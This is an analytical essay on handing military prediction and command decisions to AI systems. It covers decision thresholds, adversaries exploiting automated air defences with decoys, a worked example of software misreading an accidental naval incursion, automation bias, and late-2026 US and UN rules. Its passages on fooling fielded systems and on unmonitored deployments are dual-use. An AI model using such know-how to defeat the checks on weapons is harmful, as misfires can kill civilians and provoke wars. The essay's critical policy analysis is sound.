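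A machine can retain every figure in a long briefing and monitor a radar screen without tiring. People under stress sometimes misread correct information. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computer system recorded that it was climbing.

People are often poor at prediction in calmer conditions too. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts over many years. On average, the experts did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. Critics of machine judgement therefore have to compare it with how well officers and ministers actually judge.

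Each of these arguments has a limit. Speed is valuable when waiting does more harm than a mistake would, which is usually true of an incoming missile. It is seldom true of a diplomatic incident, where a government may have hours or days and can learn more by waiting. Tetlock's statistical rules relied on past cases, and there have been very few severe crises between nuclear powers.

Consistency also has a drawback. Suppose 100 radar posts see the same odd signal, and each officer has a separate 2 per cent chance of mistaking it for an attack. About two officers will raise a false alarm, and the other 98 can contradict them. If all 100 posts run the same program, they will all make the mistake or all avoid it.

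### Prediction, judgement and command

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay (2022) divide a decision into parts that include prediction and judgement. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a radar track is an enemy aircraft, while judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. They argue that machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and human judgement. A machine should do well when its data are good and people have made their judgement clear beforehand, but in war both conditions are often missing.

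A simple rule shows how the two parts combine. Let p be the probability that an approaching craft is about to attack, C_f the cost of firing at a harmless one, and C_m the cost of failing to stop a real attack. Firing costs less on average when

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

If failing to stop an attack is nine times as bad as firing at a harmless craft, as it might be for a warship in the middle of a war, the crew should fire whenever p, the probability of an attack, is above 10 per cent. If firing at a harmless craft is three times as bad as failing to stop an attack, as it might be in disputed waters in peacetime, they should fire only when p is above 75 per cent. If a machine reports p = 50 per cent in both cases, the crew should fire in the first and not in the second, even if the two estimates are equally accurate.

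Defenders of delegation can reply that commanders already make such judgements in advance through rules of engagement, which a machine can apply. This argument is good for missile defence, where the stakes change slowly, but weaker for a crisis, in which leaders may not know what an outcome is worth to them until they face it. Defenders can also reply that language models can weigh outcomes themselves. The models can write such an assessment, but in Payne's simulated crises GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in scenarios with deadlines, so an organiser could not take its stated priorities as settled.

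Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen (2023) go further in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*. They argue that machine learning is inductive, drawing general patterns from past examples, while command requires abduction, which means finding the best explanation for incomplete and puzzling evidence. If an enemy column stops short of a bridge, for example, a commander has to think of possible reasons, such as a trap, a lack of fuel or a quarrel between generals. Hunter and Bowen conclude that more data and computing power cannot make such machines fit for command, in battle or in strategy as a whole.

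The distinction is useful, but it doesn't prove that machines can never do this. Ataraxos infers which pieces its Stratego opponent is hiding, which is a kind of explanation from incomplete evidence. But it chooses from a fixed list of pieces, and there is no such list of reasons why a column might stop. Language models can suggest reasons that nobody gave them in advance, but experiments are needed to show whether they suggest the right ones. On the WGSR-Bench questions about opponents, people without special training did far better than the models of early 2025.

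Human commanders also fail to imagine what an enemy might do, as the kamikaze attacks showed. The argument is therefore a better reason to demand tests of a machine's explanations than proof that the machine must fail them.

### An adversary who studies the machine

In a war, the enemy will look for ways to make the machine fail. Suppose an air-defence battery holds 16 interceptors and automatically fires two at anything its software classifies as a missile. An enemy who learns this can send eight cheap decoys, then attack once the interceptors are gone. He can learn it by flying drones near the base beforehand and recording which ones draw fire.

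An adversary may also want the machine to attack the wrong target. In a June 2026 letter, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents. He argued that if an American weapon killed an ally's citizens, the ally might close its bases or airspace to US forces.

Military designers can respond by keeping the software secret, changing it often, and having it choose at random among actions of similar value. Secrecy helps less once an enemy has captured a drone or watched hundreds in action, and updates may leave the underlying weakness in place, as they did with KataGo. Random choice makes a patrol harder to predict, but it doesn't stop a sensor from mistaking a decoy for a missile.

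Enemies also study human commanders, and a patient opponent can exploit an officer's habits, but the same trick may fail on her replacement. A trick that works on one copy of a program will usually work on every copy until someone notices the flaw and repairs it.

Operators may take a long time to notice that an adversary has deceived their system, because a successful deception can look like an ordinary miss. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so the answers may change.

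No published military trial has given a skilled opponent months to defeat a fielded system. The Marine Corps tournament comes closest, but it uses a simulation. We therefore don't know how long an ordinary enemy would need to defeat a fielded system.

### What a wrong opponent model costs

The harm a wrong opponent model can do depends on what is at stake and how soon someone can correct the error. In a single engagement, a program that wrongly predicts an enemy pilot will break left may lose an aircraft, but the mistake is visible within seconds and the other aircraft in the formation can react.

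In a battle, the same kind of mistake affects the rest of the operation, even if the plan is otherwise sound. Suppose a planning program predicts that the enemy will cross at the northern bridge, and the commander sends her reserve there. If the enemy crosses in the south, the reserve is six hours away by road, and the fuel and ammunition are also in the north.

In a crisis, the other side responds to what it thinks a move meant, so a machine that misreads a signal as hostile can provoke the hostility it wrongly predicted. Suppose two states, Aland and Borland, are at peace but dispute a strait. One night a Borland patrol boat crosses the line that both navies normally respect and switches on the radar that aims its missiles. Its captain, who took command last week, has misread his position, and one of his crew has pressed the wrong switch.

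An Aland warship has software that estimates the chance of an attack. Before the incident, the software put the chance that Borland would attack that night at 2 per cent. It assumes that a boat about to attack would behave like this 80 per cent of the time, and that a boat with no such intention would do so one night in 1,000, because its designers trained it on the conduct of skilled crews. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack is now

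(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.94.

Borland has recently given many boats to inexperienced captains, and with such a captain the same thing happens by accident one night in 20. If the software allowed for this, the answer would be

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.25.

Aland's leaders think that sinking a harmless boat would be three times as bad as failing to stop a real attack, so the ship should fire only if the chance of an attack is above 75 per cent. The ship waits if its software uses the right model, but fires if it uses the wrong one, which does not allow for mistakes and so treats them as signs of intent.

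Borland's government knows that its captain was lost. It may assume that the Aland crew could see this too and conclude that Aland wanted a pretext for war, when Aland's action resulted from a programming assumption.

Waiting would have helped even with the wrong model. Suppose other Borland boats would start moving within ten minutes in 90 per cent of real attacks, but on only 5 per cent of other nights. If none moves in that time, the software's estimate falls from 94 to 63 per cent, and the ship holds its fire. With the better model, the estimate falls from 25 to about 3 per cent.

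Allowing for mistakes does not remove the danger. If Borland learns that Aland makes allowances for lost captains, it can send an attacker who behaves like one. The one-in-20 figure would also be hard to estimate, since neither navy publishes its errors. A cautious designer would try several values and have the machine refer the decision to a person when those values lead to different actions.

### Whether human approval corrects the error

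An officer who has to approve the shot could stop it, but only if she has reason to doubt the machine. If she sees "94 per cent hostile" on a screen, she cannot tell that the figure is based on the assumption that the captain is skilled. She would need to see that assumption, or know from another source that Borland's crews are inexperienced.

Experiments show that people can trust automated aids too much or too little. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a highly reliable but imperfect automated aid. These participants missed events that the aid failed to report, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found the opposite tendency, which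 they called algorithm aversion. People became less willing to use a forecasting program after seeing it make mistakes, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied both distrust of AI and over-reliance on it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave some of them advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and self-confidence also affected people's choices.

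This suggests that a short course on AI could make an officer more trusting without making her better at spotting errors. The participants were members of the public, though, and their mistakes wouldn't kill anyone. Identifying an aircraft also has a correct answer that a trained eye can find, whereas no screen shows the captain's intention in the strait.

Even a useful check can increase the total number of errors. Suppose a system recommends firing 1,000 times and is wrong 50 times. An officer rejects half of the wrong recommendations, which prevents 25 mistaken shots, but she also rejects 4 per cent of the right ones, which lets 38 real attacks through. The number of errors rises from 50 to 63. Whether her approval is worth having depends on what each error costs:

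| Setting | Cost of firing at a harmless craft | Cost of missing a real attack | Gain from 25 prevented shots | Loss from 38 missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warship in wartime | 1 | 9 | 25 | 342 |
| Disputed waters in peacetime | 3 | 1 | 75 | 38 |

Human approval therefore makes most sense where a mistaken attack would do great harm and there is time to check. It is least suited to close missile defence, where a crew can decide when to switch the system on and what area it may cover. Patriot crews had to decide under pressure whether to fire, and in 2003 requiring the crew's approval did not prevent the Tornado from being shot down.

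Sometimes a person does correct the machine. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false, partly because he expected a real American attack to involve many more. He had a better model of the opponent than the machine did, and a few minutes to use it. People remember the case because he was right, so it doesn't show how often other officers would be right.

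### The rules in December 2026

The main US policy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They may exercise that judgement by choosing the place, time and kind of target before switching the weapon on, and need not approve every shot. Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive bans no particular weapon (Breaking Defense).

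DoD Directive 3000.09 calls for evidence that an autonomous weapon system works as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* also lists a demonstration of reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions. Testing against adaptive adversaries is the right way to look for the kind of weakness found in KataGo, but the directive does not specify how long the mock adversary may practise or how much they may know about the software. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the tests are.

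A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest known. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that commanders remain accountable for meeting their obligations, which is different from requiring them to approve an attack beforehand.

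International talks have produced no new requirement on either point. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They may recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Until states agree on one, existing humanitarian law applies. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists its main duties as distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians and taking feasible precautions to protect them.

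About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a requirement for human judgement or for tests against a determined adversary.
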